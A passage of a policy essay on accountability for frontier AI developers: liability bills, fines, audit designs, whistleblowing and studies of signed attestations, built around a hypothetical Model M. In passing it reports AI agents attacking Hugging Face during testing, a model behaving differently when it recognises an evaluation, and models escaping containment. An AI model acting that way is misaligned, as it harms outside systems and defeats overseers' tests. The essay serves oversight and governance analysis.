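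The second bill, which is tougher, would make a developer strictly liable for catastrophic harm from its model, such as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). Victims would not have to prove a defect, so neither the quality of the testing nor the truth of any attestation would affect whether the developer had to pay.

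A safe harbour protects a developer from some lawsuits if the developer meets stated conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, proposed in 2025, would shield developers from many lawsuits over mistakes made when professionals such as doctors use AI, if the developers publish technical documents about their models. An early version of California's SB 813, also from 2025, would have given a developer a defence in injury lawsuits if a licensed private body had certified its model.

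| Proposal | What compliance does for the developer in an injury suit | Who checks the developer's claims first |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Gives no special protection | Independent evaluators |
| Product liability model bill | Good testing counts in its favour but doesn't decide the case | Nobody; the court looks afterwards |
| Strict liability model bill | Nothing, once the harm is catastrophic | Nobody; testing is not at issue |
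| RISE Act | Blocks many suits over professional use | Nobody |
| SB 813, early version | Provides a defence | A licensed private certifier |

There is a reasonable case for safe harbours. Developers do not know what a jury will consider reasonable care, and some may respond by spending on lawyers instead of testing. A clear reward could persuade them to adopt standards they would otherwise ignore. Kierans and colleagues cite the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps liability for nuclear accidents in the United States, as an example of how a cap can encourage companies to adopt strict safety standards.

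In return for its liability cap, the nuclear industry must have each reactor licensed by the government, buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together could provide roughly $16 billion after an accident. A safe harbour based on a developer's own attestation would take away victims' claims on the basis of a document that nobody had checked. The early version of SB 813 was more defensible because it required an outsider's judgement, although a certifier that competes for developers' business has a reason to be lenient.

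The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed outside assessors from nearly all suits over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed, with an exception for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. It would not give the developer this protection.

### Whether the fines are large enough to deter

A company that cares only about money will lie when its gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. Suppose Model M's developer stands to gain $50 million by releasing now with a false attestation instead of retesting first, and that it has a 20% chance of being caught. To deter it, a fine F must satisfy

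0.20 × F > $50 million, so F > $250 million.

If a developer gains $50 million from a false attestation and has a 20% chance of being caught, its expected fine under SB 53 for a single violation is at most $200,000, because the maximum fine is $1 million. Its expected net gain is therefore at least $49.8 million. Even certain detection would not change its decision, since it would still gain at least $49 million.

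| Sanction | Maximum | What it takes to reach $250 million |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 250 violations |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | 84 violations |
| FRONTIER Act, false model report | $1 million per violation, per day | 250 days, if the violation continues |
| California unfair competition law | $2,500 per violation | 100,000 violations |
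| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover | Turnover of about $8.3 billion |
| False Claims Act | Three times the government's loss, plus penalties | A loss of about $83 million |
| Section 11, Anthropic's offering | Investors' losses below the offering price | A loss of about 26 cents a share |

The required fine depends heavily on the chance of detection. If audits raised that chance to 80%, a fine of just over $62.5 million would be enough. At a 20% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $500 million if the law required proof that the developer knew the statement was false and prosecutors could prove this in only half of detected cases.

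This calculation is simplified. Companies also fear losing customers and staff, most executives do not lie whenever it would be profitable, and a court order to withdraw the model could take away the whole gain. Still, the calculation shows that SB 53's fine is a weak deterrent by itself, and that the law's main value may be the documents it makes available to investors, customers and injured people who can sue for more. Anthropic's framework proposes fines that rise with repeated violations and with global revenue, which would strengthen deterrence for the largest companies.

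### Harm larger than the company

Bigger damages awards cannot fully solve the problem for catastrophes. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company has too little reason to prevent harm it could not fully pay for, because it can lose no more than it owns.

A safeguard like the earlier one, which cuts the chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, would prevent $2 billion of expected damage. If Model M's developer has only $100 billion to lose, bankruptcy limits its loss to that amount, so the safeguard saves it only $100 million in expected losses. If the safeguard costs $200 million, the developer will not buy it, even under the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill. Liability insurance helps only if the cover is large enough and the insurer monitors the developer's precautions.

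A penalty for a false attestation partly avoids this problem, because the state can collect it before any catastrophe, while the company can still pay. A large developer could afford a $250 million fine, and the fine would make concealing the missing safeguard expensive. But it would not make the developer buy the safeguard. A regulator needs the power to require precautions directly to do that.

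### A discount for owning up

A developer may discover that its own statement was false. Suppose the chief technology officer learns six months after release that a team leader deleted Model M's one success from the log. The developer will be fined if it reports the deletion, but might avoid a fine by staying silent.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that the law should charge a company that confesses slightly less than the fine it would expect to pay if it kept quiet. With a $250 million fine and a 20% chance of detection, the expected fine is $50 million, so a charge of $49 million would make confessing cheaper. A company deciding whether to lie would still expect to lose nearly $50 million, so deterrence barely weakens, and the regulator saves the cost of an investigation. For AI, confession also lets the regulator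 learn about the danger while people are still using the model.

Offering developers a lower penalty for confessing to a false attestation cannot work well when fines are small. Under SB 53, that penalty would have to be below $200,000 for a developer to be better off confessing than staying silent. Private lawsuits further discourage confession, because confessing to the regulator gives investors and victims evidence they can use in court. A lawmaker could keep confessions confidential for a while, but that would delay warning the people at risk from the model.

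### Who really pays when an officer is liable

Personal liability is meant to fall on the person who decides what to sign, but the company or its insurers often pay instead. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, a company may generally cover an officer's legal costs, and often settlements with outsiders, if the officer acted in good faith. Insurance covers much of the rest. After the 737 MAX crashes, shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety. The case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

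Insurance policies typically exclude deliberate fraud once a court has established it, and SEC settlements usually forbid individuals from passing their fines on to an employer or insurer. California law bars insurance for penalties the state wins under its unfair competition law. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would void contracts that make other businesses cover a developer's liability, but it would not stop the developer from protecting its own officers from liability.

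Another option is to take back the officer's pay. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the SEC can recover a year of bonuses and share profits from a chief executive or chief financial officer if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts. A federal appeals court held in *SEC v. Jensen* that this applies even when someone else committed the misconduct, and another has barred companies from reimbursing the officer. A similar rule could apply to bonuses for launching a model.

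Taking back the bonus would not be enough to deter a dishonest officer. If Model M's officer earns $2 million for an early launch and faces a 20% chance of losing it, the expected loss is only $400,000. A rule for deliberate lies would need an additional penalty that the officer must pay personally. For an officer who was careless but not dishonest, losing the bonus may be about the right penalty.

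### Vague wording and missing tests

Heavy personal liability could make attestations worse. It gives Model M's officer even more reason to sign the vague version. A lawyer might also advise against any test whose result would be awkward to explain, since a plaintiff could use a log of even one success as evidence, and skipping the test leaves no log. Cautious people might refuse the job and leave it to someone less worried about the risk.

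The objection is right about a law that punishes false statements but lets the developer choose both the wording and the tests. A law that sets both can avoid most of the damage. A regulator can prescribe the items in the bounded statement, so that the officer cannot just say the model was "adequately" tested, and can make "we did not test for this" a legal answer. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill makes it risky to skip tests, because poor testing counts towards a finding that the model was defective. The bill also requires developers to keep test records for at least six years, and lets a court assume that any records they fail to produce would have counted against them.

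No list of required tests will cover every experiment an evaluator might think of, so the objection still has some force. Managers who fear prison may well tell the evaluator not to run the extra ones. Lawmakers could reserve personal penalties for officers who knew that a statement was false or deliberately avoided finding out, and fine the company for careless mistakes. An officer who ran an extra experiment and reported a bad result would then face no personal penalty under the attestation law, although the company might have to postpone its launch.

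## Audits after the attestation is signed

A fine deters a lie only if someone is likely to discover it. For the developer that stood to gain $50 million, raising the chance of detection from 20% to 80% cut the necessary fine by three quarters. Lawmakers who cannot pass large fines could therefore improve audits instead. An after-the-fact audit takes place once the officer has signed, when customers may already be using the model.

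### Four ways to time a check

| Design | What it can recover | Access and records it needs | How long a false claim can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks | Errors in whichever claims the auditor draws, including errors nobody suspects | The auditor's right to choose; full records for every claim, since any may come up | Until a draw hits it, possibly years |
| Checks after an incident or complaint | The history behind one known problem | Logs, messages and the exact model version, frozen as soon as the problem appears | Until something goes wrong or somebody complains, possibly for ever |
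| Scheduled annual audit | Whether the company followed its procedures over the year | A year of records, and interviews with staff | About a year, plus the time to write and publish |
| Continuous assessment | Changes to the model or its safeguards | Live access to the company's systems | Days for whatever the assessor tracks, indefinitely for the rest |

Checks after an incident take the least work because the auditor knows where to look. But the first incident may be catastrophic, and the checks depend on somebody reporting it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a new federal task force telling AI companies to report incidents. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model. The FRONTIER Act would give them 72 hours, and would let the Commerce Department order an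 extra assessment of the largest developers afterwards.

A scheduled audit has a different weakness because the developer knows the date. It can tidy its files beforehand or delay a risky change until the auditors have gone. Continuous assessment removes that weakness for anything a computer can monitor, such as whether the hash of the model on sale still matches the one in the attestation, but it cannot reconstruct a conversation from before the monitoring began. Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic deep reviews of slow-moving things like governance, extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fast.

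Unlike an accountant, who cannot replay last year's sales, an auditor could run Model M's 300 attempts again if the developer kept the tested weights and the prompts. If the developer kept only the log, the auditor would have to trust it, and a team leader may have deleted the one success. Rerunning the test might not expose the deletion, because a model that succeeds once in 300 attempts on average will fail all 300 reruns about 37% of the time. The auditor would do better to compare the log with a record that the test team cannot edit, such as the computing cluster's count of jobs, which would show 300 attempts where the log had 299.

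### How many claims to check

Suppose the developer signs a long attestation with 40 separate claims, of which 4 are false, and an auditor draws 10 at random. The auditor misses all four only if every draw comes from the 36 true claims. The chance of that is the number of ways to choose 10 claims from 36, divided by the number of ways to choose 10 from 40:

C(36, 10) / C(40, 10) ≈ 0.30

The sample contains at least one false claim about 70% of the time. If only one claim is false, the chance that the sample includes it is 10/40, or 25%.

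Sampling will therefore probably catch a developer that makes many false claims, but it will probably miss a single one. If the auditor checked a new random sample of 10 of the 40 claims every year, it would take four audits on average to catch one false claim that stayed in the attestation. To have a 90% chance of catching it in the first audit, the auditor would have to check 36 claims.

These figures also depend on the auditor recognising every false claim in the sample. If half of the false claims would pass inspection, perhaps because the prompts no longer exist, the 70% falls to 42% and the 25% to about 13%. A false statement about the model's ability to help with a biological weapon also matters more than four wrong dates, so a sensible auditor would check the most serious claims every time and draw only the others at random.

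### How US car makers certify their own cars

The United States has let car makers certify their own vehicles since the 1960s. The procedure has five steps:

1. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes safety standards, with the procedures it will use to test compliance.
2. The maker satisfies itself that its vehicle complies. It may use NHTSA's procedure, simulations or engineering analysis.
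3. The maker fixes a permanent label to the vehicle certifying compliance, and sells it without waiting for approval.
4. NHTSA buys a small sample of models, usually from ordinary dealers, and has laboratories test them.
5. If a vehicle fails, NHTSA asks the maker for the basis of its certification. If the vehicle does not comply, the maker generally has to notify owners and repair it free of charge, which is a recall.

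The law forbids a carmaker to issue a certificate if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. But even a careful maker must recall and fix a car that fails. Separating the duty to fix from the question of fault would also suit AI well. If Model M's attestation turned out to be wrong, the developer could have to retest or withdraw the model immediately, before a court decided whether the chief technology officer had been careless.

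Unlike the car system, frontier AI has no published test for most catastrophic hazards, so a regulator would often have no agreed test to run in step 4. Recalls also differ. Many owners never bring in a recalled car, but a developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it for everyone within hours. If it has published the weights, however, it cannot withdraw them.

In 2022 Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, certified that its vehicle complied with federal standards, even though it has no steering wheel or pedals and several of those standards assume a human driver. The brake standard, for instance, calls for a foot control. Zoox maintained that the vehicle met the standards that applied. In 2023 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the company had relied on its own test procedures to decide that some requirements did not apply.

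In August 2025 NHTSA closed the inquiry and gave Zoox an exemption to demonstrate its vehicles on public roads. In return, Zoox had to remove or cover every statement that the vehicles met the federal standards. NHTSA never publicly ruled that the certification had been false.

The dispute lasted about three years from certification to settlement. Buying and crash-testing a vehicle would not have resolved it, because the two sides disagreed about what the standards meant. An AI developer that writes and interprets its own framework has even more room for this kind of argument, as OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. One remedy is to make the developer publish its interpretation of any unclear requirement when it signs. Another is an open exemption, which NHTSA eventually used and which lets a company operate without claiming compliance.

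### Why the auditor's test has to differ

A regulator that buys a car from a dealer avoids testing a specially prepared sample, but the car may still contain software that detects the test and changes how the car runs. Volkswagen's diesel software, for example, detected laboratory tests from signals such as steering movement, speed and running time.

Researchers exposed this without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to know how American diesels performed on real roads, and engineers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three cars. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test in a California laboratory.

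Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars and found that emissions were still too high. The company admitted the cheating in September 2015, after the regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels. By then it had been selling the affected cars in the United States for about seven years.

American emissions rules were stricter than self-certification, since the government had to approve each model before sale. But approval rested largely on the maker's own results from a test the maker knew in every detail, so it gave little protection against deliberate cheating. The power to approve mattered later, because regulators could refuse the next approval. A regulator that only receives attestations cannot do this, and may need a court to get the same admission.

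The closest AI equivalent of a road test is to use the model as a customer would. An auditor could buy access through ordinary accounts and mix dangerous tasks, or harmless stand-ins for them, into realistic work. This guards against a developer giving auditors a more cautious version of the model, and partly against a model behaving differently when it recognises an evaluation. The auditor would still need tests with the safeguards off, because ordinary accounts show how well the safeguards work but little about what the model could do without them. The developer would also need to agree in advance not to block the auditor's accounts, without learning which accounts they are.

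### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best experimental evidence on outside auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Many polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this arrangement for 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random.

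At those 233 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated the auditors' readings at a random sample of plants soon after the auditors left. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates. When the engineers repeated the measurements, they found that the true share was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests they made up or adjusted the numbers. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. If pollution levels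 followed a bell curve, the average cut would move the median plant to about the 42nd percentile.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. It also concerned a quantity that an engineer can measure again to check the first result, but no such measurement can show whether Model M's testing was "adequate". Gujarat had plenty of auditors to assign at random, while few organisations can examine a frontier model and some of them already work with the developers. Still, the auditors who reported 7% when the true figure was 59% were mostly licensed professionals doing a fairly simple job, and an AI auditor with a handful of very rich potential clients would face at least as much pressure.

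### What the AI proposals require

The first of the FRONTIER Act's two layers of outside checks is a yearly compliance audit of whether a large developer followed its own framework. Under the U.S. House text, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must describe any material departure from the framework and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

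These rules deal with the crudest conflicts of interest but leave out the central reform in Gujarat, since the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a more accommodating one next year. The developer may also stop auditors from taking notes or removing copies for security reasons, which is understandable when the files describe how to get around a model's safeguards. But an auditor without working papers would struggle to defend its conclusions later, and nobody else could easily check them.

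The second layer, for the largest developers, is the adequacy assessment, in which a licensed assessor judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. If the assessor determines between regular reports that an earlier finding of acceptable risk no longer holds, it must send a supplemental report within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. Both the assessor and the developer keep the supporting materials for at least five years.

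The Commerce Department could order another assessment to reproduce an assessor's findings, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. The department would choose when to do this, though, and random repeats would probably have more effect on assessors who are never caught. Assessors could also lose their licences if a model they had verified turned out not to meet the bill's standard for acceptable risk, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives them a good reason to look hard for problems, but it may also tempt them to recommend every conceivable fix to protect their licences.

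The assessor's protection from lawsuits has an exception for wilful misconduct, but injured people would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An assessor that followed the bill and the department's guidance would be protected from liability as a matter of law. The bill forbids assessors to knowingly misrepresent anything material, but the civil penalties in that part of the bill apply to developers, so the main sanction for a dishonest assessor is the loss of its licence.

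The argument for this near-immunity better supports a limit on damages. No firm could insure itself against a share of a trillion-dollar disaster, and without protection there might be no assessors. But a cap at some multiple of the assessor's fees would keep the firms in business and still leave them with something to lose. Accounting firms audit companies far larger than themselves, and shareholders can still sue the auditors.

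Illinois's SB 315 requires auditors to check only whether a developer complied with its framework, so an auditor could find that Model M's developer had fully complied with a framework that asked for 300 careless attempts.

In October 2026, *Politico* published a rival federal draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that this draft also requires outside evaluators, but lets them certify themselves and sets no standards for their work. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not add standards later. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. The Gujarat results support his prediction, since plants there got cheap, agreeable audits from auditors they chose themselves.

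The draft would also require the department to persuade a federal court before it could block a dangerous model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators. A company that has clashed with the government understandably wants a neutral judge. But the court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model does to the developer, its users and the public. Critics point out that the draft doesn't also require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale. Hashim, a critic of the draft, says its provisions on security and on models that escape containment are better than the FRONTIER Act's. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state powers was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

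Self-certification has one practical advantage in speed. Under the FRONTIER Act, the department has 180 days to write licensing rules, and the duty to hire an assessor begins no earlier than a year after the department licenses the first assessor with capacity. If the department takes all 180 days, the first required assessment would start at least 18 months after the bill became law. Lawmakers could shorten the wait by letting provisional assessors start work first and licensing them later.

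### The White House commitment

The voluntary White House agreement of September 2026, which Duball calls the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is already in effect. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them. President Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for an outsider to get into such complex models. His description is fair, and the difficulty is a reason to be careful about who does the auditing.

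The agreement originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

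Companies must hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards, which the companies will write themselves. This could still be useful, because an auditor who arrives early can object to a weak standard before it takes effect. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line from the agreement that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps" in law. Until then, a company that misses a deadline mainly risks embarrassment.

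### How much an auditor can rule out

Two auditors who both call their work independent may have seen very different evidence, and *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference visible. At the first level, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about one system. At the second, the auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust and looks at the company as a whole. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth are not yet feasible.

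In a first-level audit of Model M, the auditor would probably repeat the developer's own figure of 300 failures. In a second-level audit, an auditor who interviewed the evaluators would have a good chance of hearing about the objection. Neither audit would reliably detect a skilful deletion from the log. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, so for the next few years even a good audit will mostly catch carelessness, omissions and clumsy lies.

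The paper also proposes making auditors more independent. Companies and auditors would disclose their financial ties, standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and staff would have to wait before moving between the two. Another body would audit the auditors, as the PCAOB does in accounting. These measures would help, but the paper leaves new ways of paying auditors to be explored, and changing how auditors were paid was part of the package that worked in Gujarat.

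### Insiders who know the claim is false

The evaluator who objected is the person most likely to know that Model M's attestation is misleading. Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that insiders are often more important than auditors in exposing misconduct. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In health care, where the False Claims Act can reward an informant, employees exposed 41% of cases, compared with 14% elsewhere. Rewards plausibly explain the gap, though the industries also differ in other ways.

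California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power over the problem. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

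The evaluator at Model M's developer would be covered. An engineer who noticed that fine-tuning had made the model more capable might not be covered if the job did not involve safety, and would then have to rely on more general laws. The FRONTIER Act has no section on whistleblowers. It would let any member of the public, including an employee, report an incident to the Commerce Department in confidence, but it would not forbid the employer from retaliating.

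Protection is harder to apply when the employer and employee disagree about why the employee was dismissed. Suppose the evaluator explains the objection to an outside testing organisation, and Model M's developer then dismisses the evaluator for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The developer says the dismissal had nothing to do with safety concerns. The evaluator replies that talking to outside testers was part of the job, and that the developer wanted to silence a critic.

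Outsiders could not tell from these two accounts who was right. A company has to be able to protect secrets, including ones that would help an attacker, and an employee can be sincerely worried about safety and still mishandle secrets. Whoever was right, colleagues who worked with outside testers would have a reason to say less to them, and auditors depend on staff who talk freely. SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include private evaluators, so its special protection would not clearly cover an employee who took a concern to one.

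The simplest improvement would be for the developer and its auditor to sign a written protocol in advance on what staff may discuss and through which channel. The law could protect anyone who follows it. Auditors should also be able to interview staff without a manager present. Internal channels alone may not be enough. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored security concerns its staff had raised months before the Hugging Face attack.

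### When an audit comes too late

The main objection to all these designs is that some harm cannot be undone. If Model M helps someone release a dangerous virus in March, an auditor who discovers in November that ten prompts were too few can explain the disaster but not reverse it. Recalls work for cars because a fault usually injures a few people before anyone notices the pattern, but with a catastrophic risk, the first accident may itself be a catastrophe.

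The objection is weaker than it seems for attestations in general. Most false claims will not lead to disaster within weeks, so an audit often has time to catch them before then. It can also stop the developer from making the same mistake with its next model. For the gravest hazards, though, the objection holds, and the natural response is to have an outsider check the claims before release.

The United States has begun to do this on a voluntary basis. The accounting firm EY reports that several leading developers agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI, a testing centre in the Commerce Department, access to their models before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes an executive order that followed, with a voluntary framework centred on cybersecurity and national security. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation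 framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the administration did not plan to publish the details and that only a select group of companies would know them. If Model M's developer announced that the government had vetted the model, the public could not find out what the government had looked for.

A narrow check before release need not take long. At ten minutes an attempt, 100 copies of Model M could repeat the 300 attempts in half an hour. Most of the time would go to skilled people trying new approaches, which might take a few weeks. The delay is a real drawback, especially for a model that would help defenders fix software, so it makes sense to require the check only where one success could kill many people and withdrawing the model afterwards would not help. The case for requiring it is strongest when the developer plans to publish the model's weights.

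Even an audit just before release may come too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before such an audit would have taken place. When the hazard is that a model escapes or attacks other systems, an outside auditor has to examine the containment before the developer starts the dangerous test or uses the model internally. The FRONTIER Act's assessments would cover internal use, and its emergency orders could restrict development itself, but neither requires anyone's approval before a test begins.

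An early check also goes out of date like any other. If CAISI cleared Model M and the developer then fine-tuned it for two more weeks, someone would still have to compare the hashes after release.

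## Whether signing changes what companies do

Requiring the chief technology officer of Model M's developer to sign could make the officer more honest, lead the developer to build better internal checks for the officer to rely on, or give outsiders new information. The available evidence comes from laboratory games, company accounts and software suppliers, and some of it applies to AI developers much better than the rest.

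### Signatures and honesty

The best-known research on signing and honesty has been discredited. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) reported that people lie less if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom. The paper proposed that signing first makes people think about ethics before they have a chance to cheat.

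In two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, people reported their own puzzle scores and travel expenses on a mock tax form and were paid based on what they reported. The researchers secretly knew the true scores, and fewer people cheated when they signed before filling in the form. A third experiment covered 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Those who signed at the top of the form reported driving about 10% further than those who signed at the bottom, even though higher mileage can raise premiums. Governments in several countries tried to apply the idea.

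Kristal, Whillans and colleagues then ran six larger experiments with 5,794 people in total (*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, 2020). The team included all five original researchers. They found no difference in dishonesty between signing first and signing last, even when they repeated the first of the original experiments with 1,235 people.

They also posted the old insurance data online, and other researchers noticed that it looked impossible. Data Colada, a blog that investigates research data, showed that the mileages were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000, with none higher. Thousands of customers had supposedly written down their odometer readings, yet nobody had rounded to the nearest hundred. The blog concluded that someone had fabricated the data, but it could not tell from the file who had done so. The journal later retracted the 2012 paper (Retraction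 Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*, 2026).

Lawmakers can therefore ignore the position of the signature on the page. Kristal and colleagues explicitly declined to say whether signing is better than not signing at all. They did mention two experiments, one of them from the retracted paper, in which signing at the bottom, where an officer would normally sign, made no difference compared with not signing.

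Other experiments are more encouraging. Dunaiev and Khadjavi (2021), in *Collective Honesty?*, paid 127 students €0.50 for each puzzle they said they had solved, after the students had put their answer sheets through a shredder that secretly left the answers readable. Nine of the 23 individuals who signed nothing overstated their scores, compared with two of the 20 who signed a declaration first. Among pairs of students who reported jointly, seven of the 21 that signed nothing overstated their scores, compared with one of the 21 that signed. The result for pairs is relevant because company statements are usually joint work, but one more dishonest pair among those that signed would have made it statistically insignificant.

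The largest test, *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), tried 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people who played an online tax game for money. Ten raised tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no significant effect, and experts were poor at predicting which oaths would work. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, offering future managers a truth-telling oath to sign cut the share of dishonest messages from 56% to 41%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found a small benefit overall, but in one of its studies the oath made people less honest.

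A promise of honesty probably reduces lying a little in games like these, depending on its wording, but an officer's position is very different. Kristal and colleagues' participants had at most about $50 at stake, and Young notes for the British Psychological Society that people could lie in the tax game without repercussions. Model M's officer has a launch and a bonus at stake and may face a penalty for lying. The officer also depends on other people's work, whereas the players knew their own scores.

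The promises that worked were also made before people had a chance to cheat, whereas an officer signs an attestation after the testing is over. If promises reduce cheating in AI evaluation at all, they are more likely to do so when evaluators promise, before a test begins, to log every attempt.

### What investors learned from certified accounts

In June 2002 the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to certify their accounts under oath. For 688 of them the deadline was 14 August. This gave economists a natural experiment, because share prices should have moved if investors learned anything new from the signatures.

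Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no significant abnormal returns (price changes beyond what the movement of the whole market would predict) among those 688 companies, either when companies certified or just after the deadline for those that had not. Haslem said in Yeager (2007), *FSU researcher*, that this was because the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad". More than 95% of the companies certified on time, and the others were already bankrupt or in well-publicised accounting trouble.

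A signature that almost everyone gives carries little information. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an 80% chance that an AI developer tested its model properly. Every careful developer signs, and so do 95% of the careless ones. After seeing the signature, the outsider should raise the estimate to

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.95) ≈ 81%.

If only 30% of careless developers were willing to sign, the estimate would rise to 93%. A careless developer would find the bounded statement much harder to sign than a statement that its model "was adequately evaluated", so the bounded statement would give outsiders more information even before anyone checked it.

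Two other studies of the 2002 order did find a reaction. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006) found in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* that share prices rose on average at companies that certified by the deadline. The gap between buying and selling prices also narrowed, a sign that investors were less worried about trading with better-informed traders. The gains were larger at companies that were under investigation, booked revenue aggressively or used Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the collapsed energy company Enron.

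*Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2003) examined 40 banking groups and estimated that their share prices rose 0.85% to 1% when their CEOs certified their financial statements. Only banks that certified at least five days early gained significantly on the day they certified, perhaps because the first few signatures settled investors' doubts about the rest. The gains were larger at banks whose assets were harder for outsiders to judge.

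Researchers studying the same order disagree about its effect on the average company, so that effect was probably small. Both positive studies found that signatures mattered more where investors had more reason for doubt. That is mildly good news for AI, because outsiders can see very little of a developer's testing. But the officers in 2002 vouched for detailed accounts that outside auditors had already examined, and the Federal Reserve also spot-checked the banks' figures. The original Model M statement has no comparable accounts or checks behind it. Share prices also reflect what matters to investors, which may not include most of the harm a model could do to other people.

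Voluntary signatures may be more informative than compulsory ones. *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies whose officers chose to certify their accounts were less likely to inflate their earnings. The paper suggests that requiring certification by law could therefore make the other companies more credible, but I doubt this follows. Honest companies may have been more willing to sign, in which case forcing the others to sign would not make them honest and would make it harder to tell the two groups apart.

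### What better internal checks cost and improved

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also requires management to assess and report every year on the company's internal controls over financial reporting, which are the procedures behind its accounts. At larger companies, the outside auditor must give an opinion on these controls too. A typical control is a rule that the person who orders goods may not approve the payment.

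These reports were expensive. An SEC survey published in 2009 found that companies spent an average of about $2.9 million a year complying with section 404 before the SEC relaxed its guidance in 2007, and about $2.3 million a year afterwards. That cost would be minor for a frontier developer but might be significant for a small company.

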